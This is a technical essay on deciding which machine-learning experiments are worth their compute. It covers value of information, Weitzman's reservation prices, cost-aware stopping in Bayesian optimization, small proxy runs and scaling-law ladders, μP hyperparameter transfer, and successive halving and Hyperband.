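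The team might also consider repeating the noisy test. This example assumes that the two tests' errors are independent. If the first result was unfavorable, a favorable second result would bring the probability back to 30%, where the team should still reject the filter, so the second test is worth nothing. If the first result was favorable, an unfavorable second result would also bring the probability back to 30%, and rejecting the filter would avoid an expected loss of 20,000 GPU-hours. That happens about 42% of the time, so the second test would save about 8,400 GPU-hours on average. It would use 20,000, so the team should run the test only once.

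When experiments are queueing, a positive net value is not enough to justify running one, because the same GPU-hours could go to another. The noisy test returns 3.4 GPU-hours for each one used, and the exact test returns 1.2. If the laboratory's other experiments return at least two GPU-hours for each one used, the exact test should wait even if nobody has thought of the noisy test.

### Results that change no action

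Raiffa and Schlaifer noted that a result has zero value if it leaves the decision maker's original choice unchanged. This holds however surprising the result is. Suppose the team had given the filter only a 10% chance of helping. A favorable result from the noisy test would then be unexpected and would raise the probability to 31%. But the filter is worth adopting only above 33%, so the team would reject it whatever the test showed. Expected information gain, which counts any reduction in uncertainty, would still be positive for this test.

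The value of a negative result depends on what the laboratory would have done without it. If a team already plans to reject a filter, an experiment showing that it wastes 10% of the compute rather than 2% teaches the team something but doesn't save any compute. The same finding would be very valuable if the team had been about to adopt the filter.

A researcher can apply this test without arithmetic by writing down, before the run, what she would do after each possible result. If she would do the same thing every time, she should drop the experiment or change it so that some result could alter her choice. She might run a larger test, or test a version of the change that takes fewer resources and so is worth adopting even if it is less likely to work.

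### Which test to run first, and when to stop

Laboratories usually have several competing ideas for the same job. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, found the best order for testing them under certain conditions. In his model, Pandora faces closed boxes, each with an unknown reward and a known opening fee. She can open them one at a time, in any order, and stop whenever she likes, but she keeps only the best reward she has found.

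Weitzman's solution gives each box a reservation price, the reward that Pandora would need to have in hand already for opening the box to exactly break even. With no delay between paying and learning, the reservation price *z* of a box with cost *c* and reward *x* solves

$$c = \mathbb{E}[\max(x - z,\, 0)]$$

Pandora should open the box with the highest reservation price next, and stop when the best reward she has found exceeds the reservation price of every closed box.

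Weitzman's example was about two technologies for making the same product. The table adapts it to two ways of preparing training data, of which a laboratory will use only one. It leaves out Weitzman's interest rate and research delays, and gives amounts in thousands of GPU-hours.

| Method | Cost of the test | Possible saving | Average saving minus cost | Reservation price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
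| Alpha | 15 | 100 or 55, equally likely | 62.5 | 70 |
| Omega | 20 | 240 with probability 0.2, otherwise 0 | 28 | 140 |

The laboratory should test omega first, even though alpha costs less to test, saves more on average and never fails completely. If omega works, the laboratory has a saving of 240 and no reason to test alpha. If omega fails, the laboratory has lost only its test cost of 20 and can go on to test alpha. The expected net payoff is 78 when omega is tested first and 75 when alpha is. A laboratory that started with alpha would still test omega, because omega's reservation price is higher than anything alpha can deliver. Starting with omega gives a 20% chance of avoiding alpha's test cost of 15, which accounts for the difference of 3. With Weitzman's interest rate and delays included, testing omega first still has the higher payoff, 56.3 against 55.9.

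The reservation price does not depend on how bad the worst outcomes are. If alpha's poorer result were a saving of 20 instead of 55, its reservation price would still be 70. But a higher best case raises the price, so Weitzman concluded that unlikely successes with large payoffs should be among the first candidates to investigate. For a test that either succeeds with probability *p* and reward *R* or fails completely, the price is *R* − *c*/*p*. When every candidate would bring the same reward, the laboratory should start with the one that has the highest probability of success per GPU-hour.

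If a few ideas are worth far more than the rest, as one of Forethought's interviewees guessed, a laboratory that ranks ideas by average payoff will test them in the wrong order. But the advantage of starting with a long shot depends on being able to test something else afterwards. Weitzman noted that a laboratory with time for only one test before a release should choose the idea with the highest average payoff. When the number of tests is limited, his rule gives the right order only after someone has shortlisted the ideas to test.

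Other assumptions fit AI research badly. Weitzman's boxes are independent, so opening one reveals nothing about the others, whereas the failure of one duplicate filter is evidence about other ways of filtering text. Pandora opens one box at a time, while a laboratory runs many experiments at once. She pays the full fee up front, but a researcher can stop a training run halfway. Weitzman listed all these limitations himself. He thought that something like his rule would survive in more realistic settings, although he called this perhaps wishful thinking.

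*Whether or not to open Pandora's box* (Doval, 2017) drops another of Weitzman's assumptions, that Pandora must open a box before taking what is inside. A laboratory can often adopt a change without testing it, which saves compute but risks a worse result. Doval found that the best order for opening boxes and the best time to stop can then differ from Weitzman's.

### Weitzman's rule in machine learning

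Computer scientists have recently turned the rule into software for hyperparameter tuning, the search for good training settings. The usual tool is Bayesian optimization. A statistical model, called a surrogate, uses the scores of settings already tried to predict the score of every untried setting and estimate how uncertain each prediction is. Many versions then try the setting with the highest expected improvement, which is the average amount by which a new run would beat the best score so far, counting a run that does not beat it as zero.

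Because runs differ in cost, a popular method divides each run's expected improvement by its cost. Xie, Astudillo and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-aware Bayesian Optimization via the Pandora's Box Gittins Index*, explain why this can mislead. If all runs cost the same, the method picks the same settings whether each run costs a cent or a million dollars. If costs vary, the method can spend too much on cheap runs that offer little improvement. For example, a laboratory with 100 GPU-hours might have to choose between a one-hour run that would certainly gain 2 points and a 100-hour run that would certainly gain 150. The method favors the one-hour run because it gains more per hour, but that run leaves too few hours for the other.

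Xie and colleagues instead gave each setting a reservation price and recalculated it from the surrogate after every run. This drops Weitzman's assumption of independence, so his proof that the rule is optimal no longer applies. In their experiments, the method matched or beat the strongest alternatives on most problems of medium difficulty and did about as well as the others on very easy and very hard ones.

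The rule also implies when to stop, which is when no remaining run has an expected improvement larger than the value of the compute it would use. To apply this, the user has to decide how much accuracy a second of computing is worth. Someone willing to spend 1,000 seconds to gain 0.01 in accuracy values each second at 0.00001. *Cost-aware Stopping for Bayesian Optimization* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2025) proves that, if the surrogate is correct, following the rule does at least as well on average as stopping after the first run.

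They tested the rule on two collections of recorded training runs, replaying each search with 50 random seeds. On LCBench's 35 datasets, the rule ranked in the top three of seven stopping rules on 21 to 28 datasets, depending on the price of computing and the method for choosing runs. On NATS-Bench's three image datasets, it was competitive on one, but cruder rules did better on the other two, such as stopping when the best score had not changed for five runs.

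Training runs also allow a finer choice, because a researcher can pause one, try another and come back. *Cost-Aware Stopping for Freeze-Thaw Bayesian Optimization* (Vu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies the stopping rule to single increments of training, such as one checkpoint to the next. Because the rule is based only on the next step, it can stop too early. In the duplicate filter example, at a prior of 10%, one noisy test is worth nothing, but two favorable results in a row would raise the probability to 64% and justify adopting the filter. If the team runs the second test only after a favorable first one, the pair is worth 18,400 GPU-hours. The pair is therefore well worth running if each test takes 2,000 GPU-hours, since the expected total is about 2,500, but stopping at once is right if each test takes 20,000, since the expected total is then about 25,000.

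Vu and colleagues found much the same pattern when they compared the one-step rule with a version that looks two steps ahead on three tuning benchmarks. When training took a lot of compute relative to the possible gain, the one-step rule did about as well in most settings. When training took little, looking two steps ahead helped on two of the three benchmarks.

*The Staged Pandora's Box* (Vu, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, extends the reservation price to experiments that run in stages, where a small proxy or an early checkpoint informs the decision to continue. Suppose the laboratory can split omega's test of 20,000 GPU-hours into a proxy that uses 5,000 and a full test that uses 15,000. Omega always passes the proxy if it works, and passes half the time if it doesn't. The laboratory runs the full test only 60% of the time, so expected compute falls from 20,000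 to 14,000 GPU-hours. Omega's reservation price rises from 140,000 to 170,000, so a good proxy moves an idea up the queue as well as saving compute.

Vu and colleagues proved that following these staged prices is optimal when candidates are independent. They also proved that no such rule can always be optimal when one candidate's result carries information about another, because a price calculated separately for each candidate leaves out what its result would reveal about the rest. Weitzman had suspected that, other things equal, Pandora should open a box earlier if its contents reveal a lot about the others, but he saw no simple way to build this into a rule.

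Hyperparameter tuning is the easiest case for all these methods. The candidates are settings of the same few hyperparameters, so a surrogate model can use the result of each run to predict how the others will do. Research ideas don't share a structure like this, so somebody has to supply the probabilities.

### Where the probabilities come from

The chance that a new idea will work has to be guessed, so a critic can fairly ask whether the calculation only makes a guess look rigorous. Raiffa and Schlaifer answered that decisions made without such numbers also rely on judgment, but the judgment is harder to see. They compared the way statisticians treat .05 and .95 to superstition about the number 13. A team that rejects the filter without testing it has acted as though the filter's chance of success were low, even if nobody wrote that chance down.

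A rough guess at the prior is often good enough, because the decision to run a test can hold over a wide range of priors. The table repeats the calculation for the noisy test with different prior probabilities that the filter helps.

| Chance that the filter helps | Decision without a test | Value of the test (GPU-hours) | Net value at a cost of 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Reject | 0 | −20,000 |
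| 20% | Reject | 32,000 | 12,000 |
| 30% | Reject | 68,000 | 48,000 |
| 50% | Adopt | 40,000 | 20,000 |
| 70% | Adopt | 0 | −20,000 |

The test is worth its compute for any prior between about 17% and 58%, so two researchers who disagree about whether the filter will work can still agree to test it. The other guesses also matter less than one might expect. The test still has a net value of 12,000 GPU-hours if a bad filter would waste 1% of the compute instead of 2%, and 20,000 if it would waste 4%.

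The objection is stronger when a laboratory uses the numbers to rank a long list of ideas. The top idea probably ranks first partly because somebody overestimated it. Weitzman's rule increases this risk, because exaggerating an idea's best case directly raises its reservation price. Automated methods have a similar weakness. Vu and colleagues found that the results of their stopping rule depended on the surrogate, and that surrogates which shared more information between settings did better. Xie and colleagues did not apply any stopping rule during the first 20 runs, because the surrogate's parameters fluctuate too much early on.

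Priors can also improve as results come in. Adam's *Learning while Searching for the Best Alternative* (1999) showed that reservation prices still give the best order for many ways of learning the odds during the search. A laboratory can improve its priors by recording its forecasts before each experiment and checking them afterwards, to see whether the ideas it gave a 30% chance succeed about 30% of the time.

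### Exploratory work and negative results

A harder problem is that the method needs a list of actions, and some of the most useful experiments lead to actions nobody had listed. A researcher with no decision in mind might track how quickly a model memorizes repeated pages and discover a better way to choose training text. Applied strictly, the method would have given her experiment no value when she planned it. *Expected Information as Expected Utility* (1979) raises the related difficulty that scientists usually have no clear idea what their results will be worth.

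One way to judge an exploratory run is to calculate the chance of success it would need to justify its compute. A run of 20,000 GPU-hours breaks even if it has a 5% chance of leading to an idea that saves 400,000. Nobody knows the true chance, but a researcher may find it easier to say whether 5% is plausible than to estimate the chance from scratch. She can also look at how often similar runs have led to something. The method at least separates runs that need a 5% chance of success from those that need a 90% chance.

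This approach is limited because past runs are a poor guide to new kinds of discovery. Raiffa and Schlaifer thought that any analysis starts with an intuitive choice of the options worth considering, and that formal methods help only after that. Their method can compare known options but does not supply new ones. A laboratory that ran only experiments whose value it could calculate would eventually run out of good ideas to compare, so it has reason to keep some compute for work that it judges in other ways.

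A negative result can be valuable even when it doesn't help the team that ran the experiment. Suppose a team tests a filter for a big run and the filter fails. That team may gain nothing, but if five other teams were each about to spend 20,000 GPU-hours on the same test, telling them the result could save up to 100,000 GPU-hours. The experiment's value of information should therefore include its effect on decisions across the whole laboratory. To get these savings, the laboratory has to record failed experiments where other teams will find them.

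An experiment's result helps other companies only if it is published, and the company that runs the experiment has little reason to count their savings. It will therefore run too few experiments whose main use is to warn others, and publish too few of the ones it does run. A public funder that counted everyone's savings could rationally pay for a test that no single company would.

### The cost of the estimate

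Working out the value of an experiment takes effort that could go elsewhere. Raiffa and Schlaifer recommended formal analysis only for the parts of a decision where the decision maker believes it will be worth the effort, and accepted that informal judgment will often be enough. Estimating an experiment's value is a waste of time if no estimate would change whether the experiment runs.

AI labor changes which experiments are worth analyzing this way. An agent can read the plan for an experiment, list the possible results and the action each would lead to, and calculate the net value under a range of priors. At $2 per GPU-hour, the noisy test of the filter costs $40,000. Spending $2,400 on agent time for the analysis, as much as OpenAI's median researcher uses in a day, would add 6% to that. For a run that occupies one GPU for a day and costs $48, the same analysis would cost far more than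 the run itself, so the researcher should just run it.

When analysis takes less labor, a laboratory can examine hundreds of medium-sized experiments that nobody would have had time to think through, but its estimates of their chances of success don't become more accurate. An agent that gives every idea a 30% chance of success can still calculate a net value for each one, but the resulting ranking will mostly reflect how much compute each experiment needs. Whether agents can do better depends on how well they predict results, which a laboratory can measure by scoring their forecasts against the results of experiments it runs anyway.

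## Small, cheap experiments that stand in for large ones

The noisy test of the duplicate filter was a proxy, a small experiment that predicts the result of a large one. A proxy can save compute by using a smaller model, less data or shorter training. The example assumed the test was right 80% of the time, and most of the test's value depended on that assumption. Researchers can check how often small runs are right by training the same candidates at both sizes, and several groups have done so since 2025.

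### Ranking candidates without predicting their scores

A laboratory choosing between two datasets only needs a proxy to show which would do better at full scale, not how well each would do. Suppose small models trained on the two datasets finish with losses of 3.4 and 3.5, and large ones with 2.3 and 2.4. The small models' losses are 1.1 too high in both cases, but the same dataset comes out ahead at both scales. Ranking candidates is easier than predicting their full-scale results because errors that affect every candidate equally cancel out in the comparison.

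Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, define a proxy's decision accuracy as the share of pairs of datasets it ranks correctly, so guessing would score 50%. They used the training setup of OLMo, the Allen Institute for AI's open family of language models, to train 1,050 models, covering 25 versions of the pretraining data and 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds for each combination. They counted a dataset as the better of a pair if its billion-parameter models had the higher average accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. Models of 150 million parameters ranked the pairs correctly about 80% of the time.

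These proxies took much less compute to train than the models they stood in for. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, and every model in the study was trained on 100 tokens per parameter, so compute grew with the square of model size. A fully trained 150-million-parameter model used about 2% of the compute of a billion-parameter one.

The 80% is an average over all 300 pairs, many of which contain very different datasets. A laboratory improving an already good recipe mostly chooses between datasets of similar quality, and *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes that rankings are more likely to flip when scores are close or the evaluation is noisy. For some datasets, the accuracy of identical billion-parameter models varied between seeds with a standard deviation of up to two percentage points. Decision accuracy is therefore probably below 80%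 when datasets are similar, although choosing the wrong one then does little harm.

The choice of score also matters. A small model gets most hard questions wrong whatever its training data, so counting correct answers reveals little about the data. Magnusson and colleagues got a clearer signal from the probability the model assigned to the correct answer. With such scores, decision accuracy passed 80% on several benchmarks, including two coding benchmarks, using 0.01% of the large model's compute.

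### Comparing curves instead of points

Ranking candidates at one size assumes that their order is the same at every size. The assumption fails when one candidate gains more from extra compute than another, because their curves then cross. To detect this, researchers train each candidate on a ladder of increasingly large models and fit a scaling law, a formula that predicts loss from compute:

$$L(C) = E + \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

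Here *C* is the compute of the run, *E* is the floor the loss approaches with unlimited compute, *A* sets how far above that floor the smallest run's loss is, and α sets how quickly the gap shrinks as *C* grows.

Suppose a laboratory is comparing its current model design with a new one that reads only the most recent text. The new design learns quickly, but the lowest loss it can reach is higher because it can never use earlier text. The laboratory trains both designs at three sizes, each using ten times the compute of the one before. The full-scale run will use 10,000 times the compute of the smallest. (The numbers are invented.)

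| Compute (smallest run = 1) | Loss, current design | Loss, new design | Compute efficiency of the new design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.500 | 3.400 | 1.56 |
| 10 | 3.050 | 2.950 | 1.91 |
| 100 | 2.735 | 2.725 | 1.09 |
| 1,000 (predicted) | 2.515 | 2.613 | 0.32 |
| 10,000 (predicted) | 2.360 | 2.556 | 0.06 |

After the smallest run, the laboratory would pick the new design. A second size would make it more confident, because both losses fall by 0.45 and the new design keeps its 0.10 lead. At the third size, the current design's loss falls by another 0.315, which is 70% of its previous gain, while the new design's loss falls by 0.225, only 50% of its previous gain. With equal tenfold steps in compute, the scaling law makes each gain a constant fraction of the one before. The next gains should therefore be about 0.22 and 0.11, and the current design moves ahead soon after the third size. The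 laboratory needs at least three sizes because the formula has three unknowns. Two sizes can't determine the floors, which are 2.0 for the current design and 2.5 for the new one.

The last column is the compute the current design would need to match the new design's loss, divided by the compute the new design used. A value above 1 means the new design is more efficient. At full scale, the current design would need 6% of the new design's compute to match its loss. The six ladder runs together use 222 units of compute, about 2% of one full-scale run.

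Three points determine three unknowns exactly, so the fit gives no sign of error. If seed noise had made the new design's third loss 0.05 lower, the formula would have put it slightly ahead at 1,000. Developers therefore use longer ladders and test the prediction on a larger run. *ArchSpace* (2026) provides ladders at five compute budgets for two open model designs, Qwen3.5 and OLMo3. It tunes the learning rate and batch size separately for every combination of model size and budget, and checks the fitted laws on runs larger than any on the ladder.

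Developers also use ladders to decide what goes into a final run. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a ladder from about 300 million to 6 billion parameters for a model with 23 billion active parameters (those used for any given token). The developers required a trend in compute efficiency on this ladder for every proposed change to pretraining. Occasionally, they combined many changes, trained the next-largest model with all of them, and made it the new baseline if its loss matched the projection. Combining changes lets developers check many of them in one large run, but if the run misses its projection, they still have to work out which change caused the miss.

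Magnusson and colleagues tried eight ways of fitting scaling laws to their datasets, and none led to better choices than ranking at one size with the same compute. The fits can pick up noise from the smallest models, and ranking at a single size was highly accurate, which implies that few datasets really changed rank between the small and large models. A ladder is most useful when there is some reason to expect the ranking to change with size, as with the design that reads only recent text.

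### Hyperparameters that carry over between sizes

A ladder comparison is fair only if every model on the ladder is well tuned, but tuning the largest ones by trial and error takes too much compute. In 2022 researchers found a way to tune a small model and copy its settings to a large one.

The difficulty comes from a model's width, the number of units in each layer. Suppose a network's output is a sum over *n* hidden units. In the standard setup, one training step changes each weight by an amount that doesn't shrink as *n* grows, and the changes all push the output in the same direction. The output therefore moves in proportion to *n*, so a learning rate that suits a narrow network makes training diverge in a wide one. Maximal update parametrization (μP) scales the starting weights and each layer's learning rate with width, so that one step changes a layer's output by about the same amount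 at any width.

In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) found that the best learning rate for a small image classifier shifted roughly tenfold in the standard setup as the width grew from 256 to 8,192, but barely moved with μP. They then tuned a language model of 13 million parameters and copied its settings to BERT-large, Google's 2018 model with 350 million. The result beat BERT-large's published scores, and all the tuning used about as much compute as training BERT-large once. They also trained a 6.7-billion-parameter model with settings tuned on a 40-million-parameter one. It beat the published results of the GPT-3 version of the same size, and the tuning used 7% of the pretraining compute.

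The method did not transfer weight decay, which pulls weights toward zero during training, and the best settings might differ for other data or tasks. The original rules also covered only older optimizers (the algorithms that adjust the weights after each batch). Newer ones such as Muon and SOAP treat a layer's weights as a matrix instead of adjusting each weight separately. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) derived rules for these in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*. For some of them, the best learning rate still drifted at realistic widths until the team added another normalization step. They also found that weight decay does transfer if it shrinks in proportion as width grows.

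Instead of relying on the theory, many developers now find the best settings at several small model sizes, fit a power law, and extrapolate to the large model. This assumes that the trend continues, as does using a scaling law to predict a larger model's loss.

### Reproducing large-scale failures in small models

Researchers can also use a proxy to predict failures in large runs. Teams training very large models had reported that runs collapsed at settings that worked well for small models, and few researchers had the compute to study why. Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* that small models fail in the same way at higher learning rates.

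One of these failures involves attention, which a language model uses to weigh earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. If the attention scores grow too large, the model puts all its weight on a single token and training breaks down. Researchers had seen this in an image model with 22 billion parameters. The learning rate that triggers the failure falls as models grow, so raising the learning rate makes a small model fail the way a large one does at an ordinary rate. Normalizing the vectors used to compute the scores, a fix already in use for large models, worked equally well in small ones.

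Wortsman and colleagues also predicted a training failure. They recorded the largest attention score in models of several sizes and noticed that every run with a score above 10,000 diverged. They fitted a curve to the scores and predicted that a model with 4.8 billion parameters would exceed 10,000 at a learning rate of 0.01. They trained one and it diverged, with a score close to the prediction. They studied slow breakdowns, not the sudden spikes in loss that also trouble large runs.

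This kind of proxy uses different settings from the large run, because a small model with the same learning rate would have trained without trouble. Researchers therefore have to know what causes a failure before they can build a proxy for it, and if nobody has yet seen the failure at large scale, they can't tell which setting to change.

### Rankings that changed with scale

Optimizers are the best-documented case. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared eleven of them as part of Marin, an open project to develop language models. They tuned each optimizer separately on models of up to about 520 million parameters, because earlier studies had often compared a well-tuned new optimizer with a poorly tuned AdamW, the standard choice. On the smallest models, AdamW needed up to 1.4 times as much data as the best new optimizers to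 reach the same loss. At 1.2 billion parameters, it needed only about 1.1 times as much. A scaling law fitted to these runs predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

Qiu and colleagues argue that the shrinking advantage comes from badly chosen settings. When they scaled the settings by their own rules, Muon, SOAP and Shampoo stayed near 1.4 times faster than AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With the standard rules, the advantage quickly disappeared. Small errors in settings matter because loss changes slowly with compute. With a scaling exponent of 0.05, a 2% difference in loss corresponds to a 40% difference in compute.

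Wen and colleagues checked the settings their power law predicted at 1.2 billion parameters, and the loss came within 0.003 of the best they found. But they describe that check only for AdamW. If the predicted settings for Muon were worse, Muon's advantage would have seemed to shrink even if it hadn't. Developers have since used Muon to train models with a trillion parameters, which shows that it works at that size but not that it beats AdamW there. Neither study went beyond 1.4 billion parameters, so neither tested the prediction for 7 billion.

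Sign-based optimizers use the direction of each adjustment but ignore its size. According to *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), they can beat AdamW on small models trained with very large batches, but they lose this advantage on larger models.

Small experiments can overestimate or underestimate how well a model design will work at larger sizes. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) reports that many ideas for new designs work at one small size and then fail at larger ones. Underestimates are harder to notice. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, the older design it replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy loss target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The paper estimates that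 the gap was about 77 times at 2017 compute budgets, although this extrapolates from models with fewer than 30 million parameters.

A small test would have ranked the transformer first but greatly underestimated it, and it would have rejected an idea that started out worse but improved faster with compute. A ladder of increasingly large tests eliminates ideas that look good only at small scale, but it misses those that look bad only at small scale, because nobody trains them again. A laboratory could find some of them by training a few rejected ideas at the next size, especially those whose loss falls unusually fast as compute grows.

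Scaling laws have also misled companies' planning. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI fitted a law which implied that developers should put most additional compute into bigger models and relatively little into more data. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. The two recipes nearly agreed at the sizes the first study tested, but diverged at larger ones. Later work traced the first study's error partly to its small models and to details such as leaving some parameters out of the count. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that switching to the second recipe cut the compute needed by a factor of about 3.7 at 2023 scale, if developers had really followed the first.

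When small training runs are used to compare datasets, the result can depend on the learning rate. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained small models on a standard dataset and on a version with stricter removal of duplicates. The standard version did better at one learning rate and the stricter version did better at a slightly higher one, so a test at a single learning rate could favor either.

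Wang and colleagues then compared 23 datasets on a 125-million-parameter model and on a billion-parameter model that they tuned separately for each dataset. At an ordinary learning rate, the two models ranked the datasets very differently. When they trained the small model with a learning rate at least 30 times lower, the rank correlation rose above 0.95, where 1 means identical order. For a single training step, the change in validation loss is approximately

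$$\Delta L \approx -\eta\, g_{\text{val}} \cdot g + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\, g^{\top} H g$$

where η is the learning rate, *g* and *g*<sub>val</sub> are the gradients (directions of steepest increase in loss) on the training and validation text, and *H* measures how sharply the validation loss curves. At a tiny learning rate the second term vanishes, leaving only how well the training text matches the validation text. So the ranking depends heavily on which validation text the researcher picks. Wang and colleagues also proved that the method preserves the order of datasets, but only for a simplified kind of network.

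Wang and colleagues' poor result at ordinary learning rates seems to conflict with the 80% in *DataDecide*. One difference is that *DataDecide* used a fixed formula to choose the settings for its large models, while Wang and colleagues tuned theirs for each dataset. A small model with default settings may predict the performance of a large model with default settings fairly well, but most developers tune their final runs.

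Proxies can fail even when the jump in size is small. Developers who run short of text train on it several times and must choose how many passes to make. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026), the best number of passes for a 50-million-parameter model was 16. Extrapolating linearly from the results at 35 million and 50 million gave 24 for an 80-million-parameter model, but the best number was 8. At 520 million parameters, 8 also beat 16 in all 12 pairs of runs. A small model also needs less text and may never have to repeat any, in which case it can't be used to measure the effect of repetition. The *Beam Model Technical Report* therefore limits the data for the smaller models on its ladder to match the shortage that the final run will face.

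Some effects don't appear in small models. In *DataDecide*, small models were barely useful for ranking datasets by their effect on two mathematics benchmarks, whichever score Magnusson and colleagues used to predict the large models' accuracy. Reinforcement learning probably has the same problem, since a model that never solves a task gets no reward to learn from, and every method then looks equally bad. Gundlach and colleagues left reinforcement learning out of their study but thought it might also work differently at different scales. The rank-agreement studies here all concern pretraining, so they provide little evidence about proxies for the later stages of training.

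### How small a useful proxy can be

The size of the smallest reliable proxy determines how many ideas a laboratory can test. The table applies the proportions from *DataDecide* and Beam to the final run of 10 million GPU-hours from the duplicate filter example, with another 90 million GPU-hours available for experiments. This split is in line with Epoch AI's estimate that final runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024.

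| Proxy | Share of the full run's compute | GPU-hours per test | Tests in 90 million GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest useful proxies in *DataDecide* | 0.01% | 1,000 | 90,000 |
| Smallest model on Beam's ladder | 0.02% | 1,700 | 53,000 |
| 150-million-parameter model in *DataDecide* | 2.3% | 225,000 | 400 |
| Largest model on Beam's ladder below the target | 6.8% | 680,000 | 130 |

If a laboratory can rely on the proxies that use the least compute, it could test 90,000 ideas, more than its researchers could think of without AI agents. If it needs proxies as large as Beam's 6-billion-parameter model, it could test only about 130. In the duplicate filter example, even a perfect answer was worth only 120,000 GPU-hours, so neither of the two larger proxies would be worth running for that question. Laboratories can save compute by stopping weak runs early, or by starting every idea on a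 small proxy and moving only the successful ones to larger proxies, as in Vu and colleagues' staged version of Pandora's problem.

Researchers disagree about whether the smallest reliable proxy has to grow as the largest models grow. If a model of fixed size is enough, a laboratory with ten times the compute can run ten times as many useful experiments. If the proxy has to be a fixed fraction of the final run, and the final run grows as fast as the compute budget, the number of useful experiments does not rise. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of the elasticity of substitution differ widely because each rests on a different one of these assumptions.

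How small a proxy can be probably depends on the question. A 40-million-parameter model was enough to tune a model more than 160 times its size, and small models rank datasets fairly well when the datasets differ greatly. New model designs seem to need larger proxies, because the gap between the transformer and LSTM curves widened as compute grew. If final runs stopped growing and laboratories turned to methods suited to small runs, as Cunningham and colleagues think they might, proxies would be close in size to the models they stood in for.

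None of the direct tests settles the question for the largest models, because they compare small models with targets of only about a billion parameters. A developer of a much larger model usually trains only the candidate that won on the small models, so it never finds out whether a rejected candidate would have done better. Training a few rejected candidates at full size would measure this directly, but each would use as much compute as the final run.

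## Dividing a fixed compute budget among many candidates

Once a laboratory has a proxy it trusts, it must decide how much compute to give each candidate. Suppose a team has written 27 versions of the duplicate filter, which differ in how similar two pages must be to count as copies. Fully testing one version takes 27 units of compute, so testing all of them takes 729. With about 100 units, the team could fully test three or four versions and ignore the rest, or it could start all 27 and stop most of them early.

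### Successive halving

Successive halving gives every candidate a short run, drops the worst ones, trains the others for longer, and repeats until one is left. The original version dropped half the candidates each round, and *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* (2015) applied it to hyperparameter tuning. A common variant keeps the best third and triples the budget for each.

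| Round | Candidates | Training per candidate | Compute if every run restarts | Compute if runs resume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 1 | 27 | 27 |
| 2 | 9 | 3 | 27 | 18 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 27 | 18 |
| 4 | 1 | 27 | 27 | 18 |
| Total | | | 108 | 81 |

The four rounds take 108 units, about 15% of the compute needed to test everything. If the survivors resume from checkpoints (saved copies of the partly trained models), the total drops to 81.

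*Faynt* (2026) describes using the method to tune a model that plays the fighting game *Melee*. The developers started with 16 sets of hyperparameters and continued training only the better half after each round, giving each remaining candidate the same amount of training in every round. The five rounds took 31 portions of training, instead of the 80 needed to train all 16 candidates throughout. For a smaller model, the last two candidates were so close that the developers kept both.

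### How many candidates to start

The team could also spend its 108 units on fewer candidates and give each a longer first run. *Hyperband* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2016) explains why the best number of candidates is hard to know in advance. A short run gives only a rough idea of a candidate's final loss. If runs converge slowly, or the candidates' final losses will be similar, the team needs long runs to tell them apart and has enough compute for only a few. If short runs are enough to identify bad candidates, it should start as many as possible.

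Hyperband avoids the choice by running successive halving several times with different starting points, called brackets. This is its schedule for a maximum of 27 units per candidate:

| Candidates at the start | Training in the first round | Later rounds | Compute without resuming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 1 | 9 at 3 units, 3 at 9, 1 at 27 | 108 |
| 12 | 3 | 4 at 9 units, 1 at 27 | 99 |
| 6 | 9 | 2 at 27 units | 108 |
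| 4 | 27 | None | 108 |

A slow starter that would be eliminated after one unit may survive in a bracket that waits for nine, and the last bracket never stops a run early. But each bracket draws its own candidates at random, so a slow starter is protected only if it is drawn in a bracket that waits long enough. Running all the brackets also takes about four times the compute of running one. In return, as *DEHB* (2021) notes, Hyperband is at most a constant factor slower than random search.

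On three image-recognition datasets, Li and colleagues found Hyperband more than 20 times faster than random search. The bracket with the shortest first runs did even better alone on two of the three, so running the other brackets wasted compute there. They recommend repeating that bracket when earlier experience shows that a candidate's quality becomes clear quickly. Hyperband also doesn't use the results from one set of candidates to choose the next, but adding Bayesian optimization can fix this.

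### Curves that cross

Successive halving works badly when the candidate leading after a short run would not finish first. *Scaling with Collapse* (Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows this in language models. Researchers usually keep weight decay fixed when they compare batch sizes. Changing the batch size then changes how far back the optimizer averages its updates, which affects how much of the improvement comes early in the run. The loss curves cross, so the loss halfway through is a poor guide to the final loss. When Bergsma and colleagues adjusted weight decay to keep the averaging constant, the curves stayed in order, and they could identify the best batch size after about 25% of training.

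When loss curves can't be kept from crossing, a laboratory can rank candidates by their predicted final loss instead of their current loss. Bergsma and colleagues train a small model with matching settings and divide its whole loss curve by its final loss to get a reference shape for larger models. As an invented example, if the small model's loss 30% of the way through training was 1.12 times its final loss, a large candidate with a loss of 2.80 at the same point should finish at about 2.80/1.12 = 2.50. In a test on weight decay, this method found a nearly optimal setting after 30% of training for a 1.7-billion-parameter model and after 10% for a 3.3-billion-parameter one. Choosing the candidate with the lowest current loss failed for the 1.7-billion-parameter model.

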